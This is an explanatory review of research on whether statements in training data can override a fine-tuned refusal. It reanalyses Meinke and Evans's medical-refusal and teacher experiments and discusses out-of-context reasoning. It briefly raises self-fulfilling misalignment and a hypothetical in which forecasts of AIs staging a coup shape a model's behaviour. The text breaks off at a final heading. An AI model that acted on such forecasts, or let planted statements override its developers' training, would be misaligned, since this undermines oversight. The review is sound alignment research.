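# Can statements in training data override a fine-tuned refusal, such as declining to give medical advice?

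## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text continues. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations, in some of which the assistant declines the user's request. The model is also trained on a large amount of ordinary writing, some of which describes what AI systems do or ought to do. These descriptions may not agree with the example conversations.

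Suppose a model is trained on many chats in which a user asks about an infected ear or a sore wrist and the assistant apologises and says it cannot help. None of the chats mentions a knee, but the training data also contain statements, outside any chat, that AI assistants should answer questions about knees. If a user then asks what to do about a swollen knee, the model might decline, as the assistant did for other body parts, or it might follow the statements and give advice. Meinke and Evans (2023) set up almost exactly this situation in *Tell, Don't Show*, and later researchers have studied the same conflict with behaviours other than medical refusal.

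### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which gives it its general abilities. Midtraining is shorter and uses more selective material, such as code, mathematics or documents on a chosen subject. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with good replies, and the model learns to imitate the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, some procedure scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn to refuse at either step, by imitating example refusals or by getting high scores for refusing.

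The term "midtraining" is recent and, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, has no standard definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. Some researchers use it for any phase between two others. Here it means training on documents after the main pretraining and before the model learns to be an assistant. Post-training data are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. The example refusals are therefore a tiny fraction of the training data, but the model trains on them late, and they have exactly the same form as its later conversations with users.

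A developer hopes to set the assistant's default behaviour, meaning what it does when neither the user nor the operator (the business that has built a product on the model) has given special instructions. A hospital could reasonably instruct its assistant to discuss symptoms, which is different from a model starting to discuss them because of something in its training data.

### Statements and demonstrations

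A demonstration is a training example that shows the behaviour. In one demonstration from Meinke and Evans, the user asks how to deal with an infected ear and the assistant's reply opens with "Sorry". A statement is a sentence or document that says what an AI does or should do without showing it, such as "When a user asks about knees, a chatbot should always answer." Meinke and Evans call statements "descriptions". Other papers use the terms declarative information (statements) and procedural information (demonstrations).

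A text's format alone does not determine whether it is a statement or a demonstration. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) wrote their statements as chats in which a user asks how a named chatbot behaves and the assistant explains. They checked by hand that no reply exhibited the behaviour, so these texts are still statements. Fiction is harder to classify. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistant, partly on stories about AIs that behave well. A story is close to a demonstration because it narrates conduct in some detail, but the model is still learning to continue a narrative about an AI and gets no practice in replying to a user.

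In the opening case, the knee is a held-out item, meaning that none of the demonstrations cover it. If the model refuses a question about knees, it has generalised from ears and wrists. A statement about knees therefore has to override only that generalisation. A statement that assistants should answer questions about ears would have to override the examples themselves. This is presumably harder, and evidence about held-out items does not automatically apply there.

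Statements can also be factual or normative. A factual statement, such as "this model gives medical advice", describes behaviour, so it is false if the same model has consistently refused to give such advice. A normative statement, such as "this model should give medical advice", is consistent with those refusals, because the model may be failing to do what it should.

Predictive statements, such as "future models will give medical advice", concern other systems or later times. This example is compatible with every refusal up to today, and a model would act on it only if it counted itself among the future models. Meinke and Evans illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which the pretraining data include documents forecasting that advanced AIs will stage a coup in 2028, the fine-tuning data contain only harmless chats dated up to 2023, and a user then writes to the model in 2028.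 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) opens with a less dramatic version of the worry, that agents trained on a great deal of discussion of misbehaving AI may come to expect AIs to misbehave, and then do so themselves. This is usually called self-fulfilling misalignment.

An explanatory statement gives a reason for the refusals, such as "it declines because it cannot examine the patient". It need not oppose the refusals, and it specifies which rule they follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that examples alone often leave the rule open. For instance, refusals to answer questions about ears and wrists fit both "never discuss the body" and "decline whatever needs an examination", but only the first rule forbids telling a user how many bones are in the wrist. A model trained on the explanation has some basis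 for choosing between the two.

A behaviour specification, the document in which a developer publishes how its model should behave, typically contains both rules and descriptions, and sometimes long justifications. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, uses it in training, and expects that explaining its reasons will make the model more likely to adopt good values. A sentence with the grammar of a description can also express a norm. Kutasov and colleagues tried several framings in their generated documents, including "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X" and "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X". The second is a factual claim about a company, but it plainly implies that Claude should be like X.

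### Out-of-context reasoning

If an operator typed the sentence about knees into the prompt, a model that followed it would only be following instructions. In the opening case, the prompt contains only a question about a swollen knee, so any effect the sentence has must come through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

This is called out-of-context reasoning, which means using information learned in training that is absent from the prompt and not written out in the reply. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and must answer immediately without writing out any steps. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally, her birth in 1989 and the winner for that year. If it had written the year down first, the reasoning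 would have been in context. Definitions vary somewhat, and Evans's requires the inference to be non-trivial.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to chatbots in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, for instance, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of these chatbots. The training data included no examples of Pangolin's answers. At test time, the prompt named a chatbot and included a question in English, and the model scored a point if its reply showed that chatbot's habit.

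The method failed when the training data contained 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. Average accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different rewordings, some as loose as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Statements alone could therefore produce a behaviour that the model had never seen attached to the chatbot's name, though far from reliably.

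Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions nearly perfectly when a new prompt asked for them. They lagged behind larger models mainly in acting on the descriptions, so a model can reproduce a rule about knees and still not follow it. Performance dropped when the model had to combine documents. In that version, the prompt asked how the assistant made by a fictitious company, Latent AI, would reply. One set of training documents linked Latent AI to Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German, and the best model averaged 9%. On the German task, however, GPT-3 models succeeded on most questions under one prompt, which is hard to explain unless they connected the two sets of documents.

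This is only indirectly relevant to the swollen knee example. Berglund and colleagues used base models, which had never been trained as assistants, and nothing in their fine-tuning data taught the model not to reply in German, so there was no refusal to overcome. Their prompts also named the chatbot or its maker. A person asking about a swollen knee gives no such cue, so the model must treat a sentence about "AI assistants" as being about itself.

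A model can also infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. Imran and colleagues taught GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots. They then showed it conversations in which the assistant had replied in German, and asked it who it was. It identified itself as Pangolin more often than without those conversations. It mostly failed to name the other two chatbots.

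Some of this may be too simple to call reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found that, in a model fine-tuned on several other tasks of this family, training had often done little more than add one constant direction to the model's internal activity, which shifted it towards a general concept such as caution. For refusals, the size of the effect matters more than whether it counts as reasoning.

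### Shift, override and log-odds

The effect can be either a shift or an override. A shift measurably changes the probability that the model refuses, but the model still usually refuses. An override changes that probability so much that the model usually answers requests its developers trained it to refuse. Someone who tries a model a few times will notice an override but probably miss a shift.

Researchers often measure these changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one reply against another. If *p* is the probability of answering and refusing is the only alternative,

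$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a model answers a medical question once in 100 attempts, its odds of answering are 1 to 99, and its log-odds are about −4.6 nats. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, to 2.7 to 99, so the model now answers about 2.7% of the time. A second, third and fourth nat raise the rate to 7%, 17% and 36%, and a fifth raises it above half, to 60%. A model that started at 40% would need only one nat to exceed half.

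Whether a shift of one nat overrides a refusal therefore depends on how firm the refusal was to begin with. A shift can be harmful even if the model still usually refuses. Over a million medical questions, a rise from 1% to 2.7% in the share answered means roughly 17,000 more answers. The formula also treats every reply as either a refusal or an answer, but an actual reply can decline to give a diagnosis and then offer a good deal of advice, so a study has to decide how to count such replies.

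### Three possible orders

Each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so training on the same statements and refusals can result in different models depending on which came first.

In every ordinary assistant, statements about AI come before the refusal training, because they are in the web pages used for pretraining and the refusals are taught in post-training. Developers have begun to use this order on purpose. Li and colleagues add a stage in which the model trains on generated documents that discuss its behaviour specification, and only then fine-tune it on demonstrations. This report uses "synthetic document training" to mean training on generated articles, reports and posts that all treat a chosen claim as true. The model still sees the demonstrations last, but the documents it has already trained on affect how it generalises from those demonstrations.

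A second experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests how the two stages can interact. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on the chatbot descriptions and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward for any reply in German was about ten times the reward for a cheerful film review, though the prompt was in English and never mentioned German. After 500 training steps, models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time. Models without those descriptions never discovered the larger reward. Afterwards, the trained models tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, contrary to what the descriptions had taught. The descriptions had led the models to the behaviour, but once the reward had reinforced it, the descriptions no longer determined when it appeared.

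Meinke and Evans mixed statements and refusals in a single fine-tuning run, so neither had the advantage of coming last. However, the statements did come after an earlier round of assistant training, because the experiment started from Llama-2 7B Chat.

In the remaining case, the model is trained on the statements after it has learned to refuse. A firm might train a finished assistant further on its own manuals, or a developer might update an old model with recent articles, some of them about AI and medicine. The new data may include no examples of refusing. Whether the model still refuses then depends on how firmly the earlier training established the refusals and on what claims the new text contains.

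## The experiment with medical refusals

Meinke and Evans published their test of this conflict in December 2023. They fine-tuned a model to refuse medical questions and answer questions about faulty household objects. They also trained it on statements that favoured answering for some held-out items and refusing for others.

The medical experiment seems to be a late addition to the paper. The abstract of an earlier workshop version by Meinke and Evans mentions only two other tasks, about weather reports and teachers, and most of the follow-up checks in the final version concern the teacher task.

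### The model and the demonstrations

The model was Llama-2 7B Chat, the smallest chat model in Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family. Meta had already given it safety training that covered medical questions. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the family, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies, and one of the three broad risk categories was "unqualified advice" on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. The guidelines asked for replies that dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then added further information if possible, rather than a flat refusal. Human raters found few violations in the finished models, but violations were relatively more common for unqualified advice, partly because some replies lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

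The original model therefore probably gave some medical advice, with caveats, and Meinke and Evans trained it to refuse outright. They do not report how it answered their questions before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much their examples increased its refusals.

The experiment used 16 body parts, including the ear, wrist and knee, and 16 objects, including a lamp, a chair and a kettle. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned these into questions by filling in three templates that suited both categories. "How can I deal with an ear that's infected?" and "How can I deal with a chair that's broken?" have the same form, so the phrasing did not indicate which questions the fine-tuned model should refuse. GPT-4 also wrote a one-sentence reply to each question, either a polite refusal beginning with "Sorry" for a body part or a brief tip beginning with "Sure" for an object.

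In each run, Meinke and Evans picked four body parts and four objects at random and removed the demonstrations about them from the training data. This left 24 demonstrations, with one question for each remaining item. Twelve were refusals and twelve were answers. GPT-4 had written nine questions per item, and most of these served as test questions.

### The statements

Each statement was a single sentence that was not part of a chat. Meinke and Evans had GPT-4 write 200 templates for statements that AI assistants should answer questions about a topic and 200 for statements that they should refuse, then filled in the names of the held-out items. They used so many paraphrases because 300 copies of one sentence had no clear effect in the earlier chatbot experiments. Berglund and colleagues had also found that rewording a tenth of the training data was enough to raise accuracy clearly above an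 untrained model's.

Meinke and Evans instructed GPT-4 to mention the topic early in each sentence, as in "When questioned about [TOPIC], chat bots should always refuse to answer." They do not explain why, but the order may help because the model trained on these sentences predicts text from left to right. Putting the topic first trains it to predict a rule about answering after a word like "knees", which is the connection it needs when a user mentions a knee.

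Within each run, the statements favoured answering questions about two of the four held-out body parts and two of the four held-out objects, and refusing questions about the rest. For example, the statements might be that chatbots should answer questions about knees and kettles but refuse questions about elbows and lamps. Only two of the eight held-out items therefore matched the case of the swollen knee, in which a statement favours discussing a body part.

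Meinke and Evans compared three training sets:

- **D** contained only the 24 demonstrations.
- **D+US** added the statements about held-out items. They call these "unrealized descriptions", because no demonstration shows the model doing what they say.
- **D+US+RS** added 200 further statements about items that did appear in the demonstrations. These "realized descriptions" were all accurate. The model read that chatbots should refuse questions about ears, for instance, and also saw a demonstration in which the assistant did so.

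The last set was meant to give the model evidence that the statements were reliable. Berglund and colleagues had found that a model acted on descriptions of a chatbot more often when its training data also included demonstrations of other chatbots' habits. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes a related effect. In one experiment, a model learned that definitions written in a certain style in the prompt helped it answer questions. It then relied on new definitions in that style and ignored new ones that resembled earlier, inconsistent definitions.

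Meinke and Evans trained the model for one pass through the data, so each demonstration appeared once. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times with different random choices of held-out items.

### The direction-adjusted effect

To measure the influence of the statements, Meinke and Evans looked at the first token of the model's reply and compared the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry". For each held-out item they calculated what they call the direction-adjusted effect, or DAE:

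$$\text{DAE} = s\left(\ln\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \ln\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right).$$

Here $p_D$ is a probability from the model trained only on demonstrations, and $p_M$ is the same probability from a model also trained on statements. The bracket is the change in the log-odds of answering. The factor $s$ is +1 if the statements favour answering questions about the item and −1 if they favour refusing, so a change in the direction of the statements is always positive.

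Suppose the statements say that chatbots should answer questions about knees. The demonstration-only model begins its reply to a knee question with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 99% of the time, and with the statements added these figures become 2% and 98%. (These numbers are invented.) Then

$$\text{DAE} = (+1)\left(\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right) = -3.892 + 4.595 \approx 0.70.$$

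If the statements instead say to refuse questions about elbows, and the probability of "Sure" falls from 1% to 0.5%, the log-odds drop by 0.70 and the DAE is again 0.70. The DAE is also 0.70 if the statements say not to discuss kettles and the probability of "Sure" falls from 89% to 80%. Although the DAE is the same in all three cases, in every 200 questions on each topic the model would answer two more about knees, one fewer about elbows and 18 fewer about kettles.

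Meinke and Evans averaged the DAE over all the test questions in each run and treated the 20 averages as their data. Their printed formula sums over the questions instead, but they describe the procedure as averaging and interpret the result as the typical change in a single log-odds. If the published figure were a sum over eight questions, the effect per question would be only about 0.07 nats.

The D+US model trained on many more sentences than the D model, and this alone might have made it more likely to say "Sure" to everything. That shift would raise the DAE of items with statements in favour of answering and lower the DAE of items with statements in favour of refusing by the same amount. Because the experiment used statements in both directions, the shift would cancel out in the average, which therefore reflects the content of the statements about particular items.

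### Results

Meinke and Evans first checked that the demonstrations had worked. The models trained on demonstrations alone chose the expected opening word for held-out items with 95% accuracy on average. They assigned "Sure" a median probability of 89% for questions about objects and 1% for questions about body parts. So a model trained on refusals for ears and wrists usually refused questions about knees too.

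Adding statements about the held-out items shifted the log-odds by 0.58 nats in the direction of the statements (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans also ran a sign test, which is based only on how many runs had a positive effect, not on the effect's size. A result this consistent would occur by chance with a probability of 0.1%. They do not report the number of positive runs, but 17 out of 20 would produce this value on a one-sided test.

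An effect therefore almost certainly exists, though its size varied widely between runs. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.77 nats across the 20 averages, which is larger than the mean. Some of this variation may come from the choice of held-out items and some from chance differences between training runs.

With the confirmed statements included, the shift was 0.42 nats (±0.36). The sign test gave a p-value of 2.1%, which would correspond to 15 positive runs. Meinke and Evans had added these statements to strengthen the effect, and in the teacher task they strengthened it slightly. In the medical experiment the estimate fell, but by far less than the margin of error, so the result does not show whether confirmation helps or hurts.

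The confirmed statements might both help and hinder the override. They were evidence that the other statements were reliable. But those about body parts all said that chatbots should refuse, and those about objects all said that they should answer, so they also repeated in words the pattern that a statement about answering knee questions had to overcome.

### How much 0.58 nats changes a refusal

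The measured shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds of "Sure" by $e^{0.58} \approx 1.79$, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.8%. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 1.2% and 2.5%. Meinke and Evans overstate the effect when they describe it as equivalent to moving from 1% to 3%, which would take 1.12 nats, almost twice the measured shift.

Rounding could explain the discrepancy. A starting probability of 1.45%, for example, would round to 1%, and a shift of 0.58 nats would raise it to about 2.6%, which rounds to 3%. The corresponding figure for the weather task, where a shift of 0.34 nats raises a probability from 20% to 26%, is correct. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall finding, and Meinke and Evans call the effect very weak and of little practical consequence.

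For refusals of different firmness, the measured shift gives these results:

| Probability of "Sure" without statements | After 0.22 nats (low end of interval) | After 0.58 nats (mean) | After 0.94 nats (high end of interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 23.8% | 30.9% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 45.4% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 nats, about eight times the mean effect, so the statements fell far short of overriding a typical refusal in this experiment. The mean effect would override a refusal only if the probability of "Sure" was already above about 36%.

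Some held-out items may have been that close. The 1% figure is a median, and 95% accuracy means the demonstration-only models sometimes favoured the wrong opening word. Meinke and Evans do not report how many items crossed 50% when they added the statements. The statements may therefore have overridden the refusal on a few weakly learned items, even though they did not override the typical refusal.

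For the demonstration-only models, the medians of 89% and 1% would be about 6.7 nats apart if "Sure" and "Sorry" were the only possible openings. On that assumption, the difference between questions about objects and questions about body parts was more than eleven times as large as the average effect of the statements. Meta's safety training may have produced part of this difference, so it can't all be attributed to the demonstrations.

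### Body parts and objects in a single average

The 0.58 nats is an average over all eight held-out items, only two of which were body parts that the statements said to discuss. The other six were body parts that the statements said to refuse, and objects of both kinds. According to a caption in the paper, the statements systematically increased the chance of medical advice about the held-out body parts. That is quite likely, but the average does not establish it.

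The overall mean could be 0.58 nats even if the statements had no effect on the two body parts, provided the other six items shifted by an average of 0.77 nats. If the other six did not move, the two body parts must have shifted by an average of 2.3 nats, which would raise a 1% chance of "Sure" to about 9%. With the top of the confidence interval instead of the mean, the chance would rise to about 30%, so the model would still usually refuse. These limits assume that the other items did not, on average, move against their statements, but they suggest that the statements are unlikely to have overridden the typical medical refusal, even though the mean pools all eight items.

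The average also combines statements that opposed the demonstrated pattern with statements that agreed with it. For example, a statement that chatbots should refuse questions about elbows agrees with demonstrations of refusing questions about body parts. Such a statement might have a larger effect because nothing opposes it, or a smaller one because the model is already likely to refuse. Meinke and Evans plotted the conflicting cases separately for the teacher task but not for the medical one.

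Here too, the DAE cancels out general drift, so it would not show whether training on hundreds of sentences outside the chat format had made the model somewhat more willing to answer every question. This is desirable for a study of what statements do, but a developer who wanted to keep medical refusals intact would care about any increase in answers, whatever caused it. Separate before-and-after probabilities for the held-out body parts would have shown both the general drift and the effect of the statements.

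### The first word and the rest of the reply

Meinke and Evans scored only the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry". The difference between a model's internal scores for two tokens equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so they could measure a shift without generating any replies. They could also detect small changes, such as a rise from 1% to 1.8%, which is fewer than one extra answer in 100 replies.

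This method's weakness is that the first word may not match the rest of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token scores with complete replies to multiple-choice questions, using models that included the same Llama-2 7B Chat. They checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written reply. The two disagreed on 66.2% of questions about public issues and 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. In its written replies, the model refused every question in the MMLU section on moral scenarios, which a score based on option letters could not reveal.

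The medical experiment is probably less vulnerable to this problem. In the multiple-choice tests, the model would often have begun with something other than a letter, such as "Sure" or a refusal, and the scoring ignored those openings. In the medical experiment, Meinke and Evans scored the words they had trained the model to begin with, and they note that in most cases these were its two most likely first tokens. Their demonstrations also consistently paired "Sorry" with a refusal and "Sure" with advice.

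The model might not keep to that pairing for the held-out items. A reply that opens with "Sorry to hear about your knee" can still give advice, and one that opens with "Sure" can still recommend seeing a doctor. Meta's testers found that early versions of Llama 2's chat models would describe a request as inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway, although the testers said that the latest versions no longer did this. Meinke and Evans sampled complete replies in one variant of the teacher task, and the models trained on statements sometimes recited the statements instead of doing the task. They report no such check for the medical questions. The result is therefore a shift in how the model starts its reply, and it is unknown how much medical advice the model went on to give.

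### The number and wording of the statements

The statements produced only a small average shift, even though they must have greatly outnumbered the demonstrations. The paper does not give the total number of statements. If Meinke and Evans filled all 200 suitable templates with the name of each held-out item, every D+US model trained on 1,600 statements and 24 demonstrations, a ratio of about 67 to 1. If they instead divided each set of 200 among the four items it applied to, there were 400 statements, or about 17 for every demonstration.

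The experiment cannot show whether the demonstrations weakened the effect of the statements, because it did not include a model trained on statements alone. If such a model had also shifted by only about half a nat, the explanation would be that a model of this size learns little from such sentences in one pass, with or without opposing demonstrations. A shift of four or five nats would have meant that the demonstrations suppressed most of the effect.

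The paper also doesn't fully explain how the templates were made. It prints two prompts for GPT-4, apparently one for each direction. The first is for paraphrases of the claim that chatbots "should always refuse" to answer questions about a topic, and the second is for paraphrases of the claim that they "should never agree" to answer. Both claims favour refusal. This is probably a copying error, because if every statement had favoured refusal, the changes for items labelled "answer" would have counted as negative and largely cancelled the others, leaving an average near zero.

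The missing prompt matters for repeating the experiment because its wording could affect the result. The templates in favour of answering may have said that chatbots should "always answer" or "never refuse". The second wording puts "refuse" near "knee", which might make a model that merely associated words more likely to refuse. The example sentences in the printed prompts contain neither "Sure" nor "Sorry". If the other templates were similar, the model had to connect a rule about answering with an opening word that the rule did not mention, which is some evidence that it used the meaning of the statements. Meinke and Evans tested word-matching explanations much more thoroughly in the teacher task.

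### The conflict that the model faced

The experiment never included a statement that directly contradicted a demonstration. The statements that called for medical advice named only held-out body parts, so they contradicted only the general pattern in the demonstrations. Only D+US+RS had statements about items that the model had seen in demonstrations, and these statements always agreed with the demonstrations.

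Twelve of the model's demonstrations also showed the behaviour that the statements called for, beginning with "Sure" and giving advice. To follow a statement about knees, the model only had to give the same kind of reply on a new subject. Meinke and Evans list as an open question whether a statement could produce behaviour that never appears in the demonstrations. An informal experiment that tried to produce refusals, rather than override them, suggests that examples of the behaviour help. 1a3orn (2025), in *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, trained a model to endorse Catholic moral views. The model refused about 80% of requests contrary to those views when its training data included some unrelated refusals, but only about 17% without them.

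The test questions gave the model a further clue. The demonstrations included a system prompt, a text placed before the user's question, which told the model that it was "a chat bot that acts as a helpful AI assistant". The statements concerned "chat bots", "AI assistants" and "language models", and this similar wording made it easier for the model to recognise that they applied to it. The user's question contained no such cue. An assistant whose system prompt gave it a name and a job at a hospital would have less help making that connection.

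These features mostly made it easier for the statements to have an effect. The statements named the exact item the user would ask about, came in large numbers and many wordings, and did not have to overturn any example. The average shift was still only 0.58 nats, which is fairly good evidence that similar statements would not override a firm refusal in a model trained this way. It is much weaker evidence about assistants in general. Ordinary pretraining data might contain more persuasive material than a bare rule about knees, such as articles that explain why an AI should give medical advice, and that material would come at a different stage of training.

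### The lack of a replication

Meinke and Evans ran the medical experiment only on Llama-2 7B Chat, a 2023 model that was small even then, though they examined the influence of model size with the teacher task. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the medical experiment on a newer model by October 2026, but researchers have since studied conflicts between statements and demonstrations with other behaviours.

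In the closest later experiment, the statements agreed with the fine-tuning data instead of conflicting with it. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on descriptions of several fictional chatbots, including one called Axolotl that used words beginning with vowels. They then fine-tuned it in seven rounds on replies that showed this habit more and more strongly. After four rounds, half the words in its replies began with vowels, a level that a model without the descriptions reached only after seven. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit. The descriptions thus helped the larger model learn the habit from demonstrations, but the experiment did not test what happens when descriptions and demonstrations disagree.

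*Tell, Don't Show* tested statements about knees with questions about knees, but a user might ask about a torn ligament without naming the joint. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were trained on conversations with a liberal or conservative slant, the resulting shift was smaller on questions further in meaning from the training data. If statements about refusals behave the same way, the effect on the ligament question would be smaller than 0.58 nats, though a statement about medical advice as a whole could affect the answers to both questions.

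## How a statement read in training changes behaviour, and when it does not

The 0.58-nat shift in the medical experiment could merely reflect a word association the model learned from training on hundreds of sentences in which "knees" appears near "answer". If so, the shift would appear for questions that use the word "knee" but not for questions that express the same idea in other words.

Meinke and Evans tested this objection with a task about teachers. The task did not need a chat model, so they could also use it to compare models of very different sizes.

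### Teachers in held-out countries

The models were trained on 300 demonstrations to complete prompts such as "Teacher from Spain:" with a short profile giving the teacher's gender, name, age and a one-sentence description. In some runs, about 80% of the European teachers were male and about 80% of the African teachers were female. In other runs, Meinke and Evans reversed the pattern. The trained models roughly reproduced these proportions for European and African countries that were not in the demonstrations.

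In each run, the statements were about six held-out countries, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. For each continent, the statements described nearly all the teachers in one country as women and nearly all those in the other as men. If Italy was held out, for example, the profiles from France and Spain might imply that most Italian teachers were men, while the statements described most as women. As in the medical task, the statements conflicted with a pattern in the demonstrations but not with any single demonstration.

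The effect was again in the direction of the statements, averaging 0.52 nats in the largest GPT-3 model and 1.46 nats in Llama-2 7B. If a model would otherwise make 20% of a country's teachers female, these shifts would raise this to about 30% and 52% respectively. Meinke and Evans estimate that a model that fully followed the statements would make about 90% of the teachers female, which would take a shift of 3.6 nats.

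The shift of 1.46 nats in the teacher experiment is two and a half times the shift in the medical experiment, though both used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The teacher model was trained for four passes through the data instead of one, and apparently started from the base model instead of the chat model. Meinke and Evans list the difference between base and chat models as an open question. Even a shift of 1.46 nats would raise a 1% chance of answering a medical question to only about 4%.

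### Controls for word-matching

The original statements already included one safeguard against a model favouring a gender merely because words for it appeared more often near "Italy". About half the templates were of the form "almost all teachers are men" and half of the form "almost no teachers are women", so words for each gender appeared about equally often in both sets.

Meinke and Evans then varied the task in four ways:

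- They left the training data unchanged but put a capital city in the prompt, so that a model trained on statements about Italy had to complete "Teacher from Rome:".
- They replaced the country in each statement with one of its largest cities and put the country in the prompt.
- They removed "male" and "female" from the statements, using words such as "men" and "women" instead, so that the words the model had to produce never appeared alongside the country.
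- They put the teacher's name before the gender in the profiles, so that the model usually had to settle the gender by choosing a name.

The average shifts, in nats, were as follows:

| Version of the task | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Capital city in the prompt | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
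| Only cities in the statements | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| No "male" or "female" in the statements | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Name before gender | not run | not run | not run | not run | 0.87 | not run |

Every value is positive, and Meinke and Evans report that nearly all the effects in these experiments were statistically significant. But the effects usually shrank when the wording of the prompt or the profile no longer matched the statements. Some of the original effect may therefore come from matching words, but not all of it does.

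The last version is the hardest to explain by word-matching, because the statements contained no teachers' names. To measure the effect, Meinke and Evans generated 1,000 profiles for each country and extracted the genders. More than 90% of the profiles included a gender, and they excluded the rest.

These controls rule out the possibility that the effect depends on identical text, but they do not show that the model reasons from a premise to a conclusion. "Rome" and "Italy" are closely related in almost any text, so a model's internal activity for the two words probably overlaps, and a change in how the model responds to one could carry over to the other without inference.

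Naming a country's capital instead of the country left between a quarter and two-thirds of the original effect. This gives a rough idea of what would happen if a user described a torn ligament without mentioning the knee. If the same proportions applied to medical refusals, which nobody has tested, the 0.58-nat shift would fall to about 0.15 to 0.4 nats.

### Weather reports, and a case with no effect

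Meinke and Evans also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on weather reports that became steadily rainier from January to October, with the trend reversed in half the runs. They held out the reports for November and December and added statements that one of these months was very sunny and the other very rainy. The statements shifted the log-odds by 0.34 nats in the expected direction (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.51).

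In a second version, the chance of rain alternated between 20% and 80% from month to month. The model learned the right figure for each month in its training data but did not continue the pattern into November and December. Statements about those two months had an effect of 0.33 nats (±0.24).

Meinke and Evans then replaced months with years, making even years mostly sunny and odd years mostly rainy. This time the model extended the pattern to years it had not seen, and the statements had no measurable effect (an average shift of −0.01 nats, ±0.22). The shift stayed at zero when they added accurate statements about years in the demonstrations.

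In the other tasks, the models extended the patterns for teachers and medical questions to new items, and the statements still had an effect. This is evidence against the idea that statements affect only cases that the demonstrations leave open. The result for years also comes from only four runs, so a shift of up to about 0.2 nats remains possible. Meinke and Evans call the result surprising and do not explain it. At the least, it means a statement about a held-out item doesn't always produce a shift.

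### The weak trend with model size

In Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiments, larger models were better at acting on descriptions, so Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on statements, but they found only a weak trend. The largest GPT-3 model had more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect in the original teacher task rose only from 0.31 to 0.52 nats, with a dip in between. When the training data also included accurate statements about countries in the demonstrations, the effect was 0.61 nats in the smallest model and 0.64 in the largest.

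Model size seems to have mattered more in some of the controls. The effect grew with size from 0.02 to 0.35 nats when "male" and "female" were removed from the statements, and from 0.08 to 0.31 when the prompt included capital cities. This may be because small models rely more on matching words. Meinke and Evans cite earlier research that traced models' predictions back to individual training examples and found that larger models drew more on examples with a similar meaning, while smaller ones drew more on examples with matching text. However, the effect did not grow this way in the version with only cities in the statements.

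The two Llama-2 models, though far smaller than the largest GPT-3 model, showed larger effects in every version of the task. In the original task, the 7B model also showed a larger effect than the 13B model. Differences in earlier training or fine-tuning can evidently matter more than size. Meinke and Evans concluded in 2023 that the lack of a clear trend gave no current cause for concern, but that researchers should keep monitoring the ability. Their largest model dates from 2020, so their size comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

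### How a statement could act on a refusal

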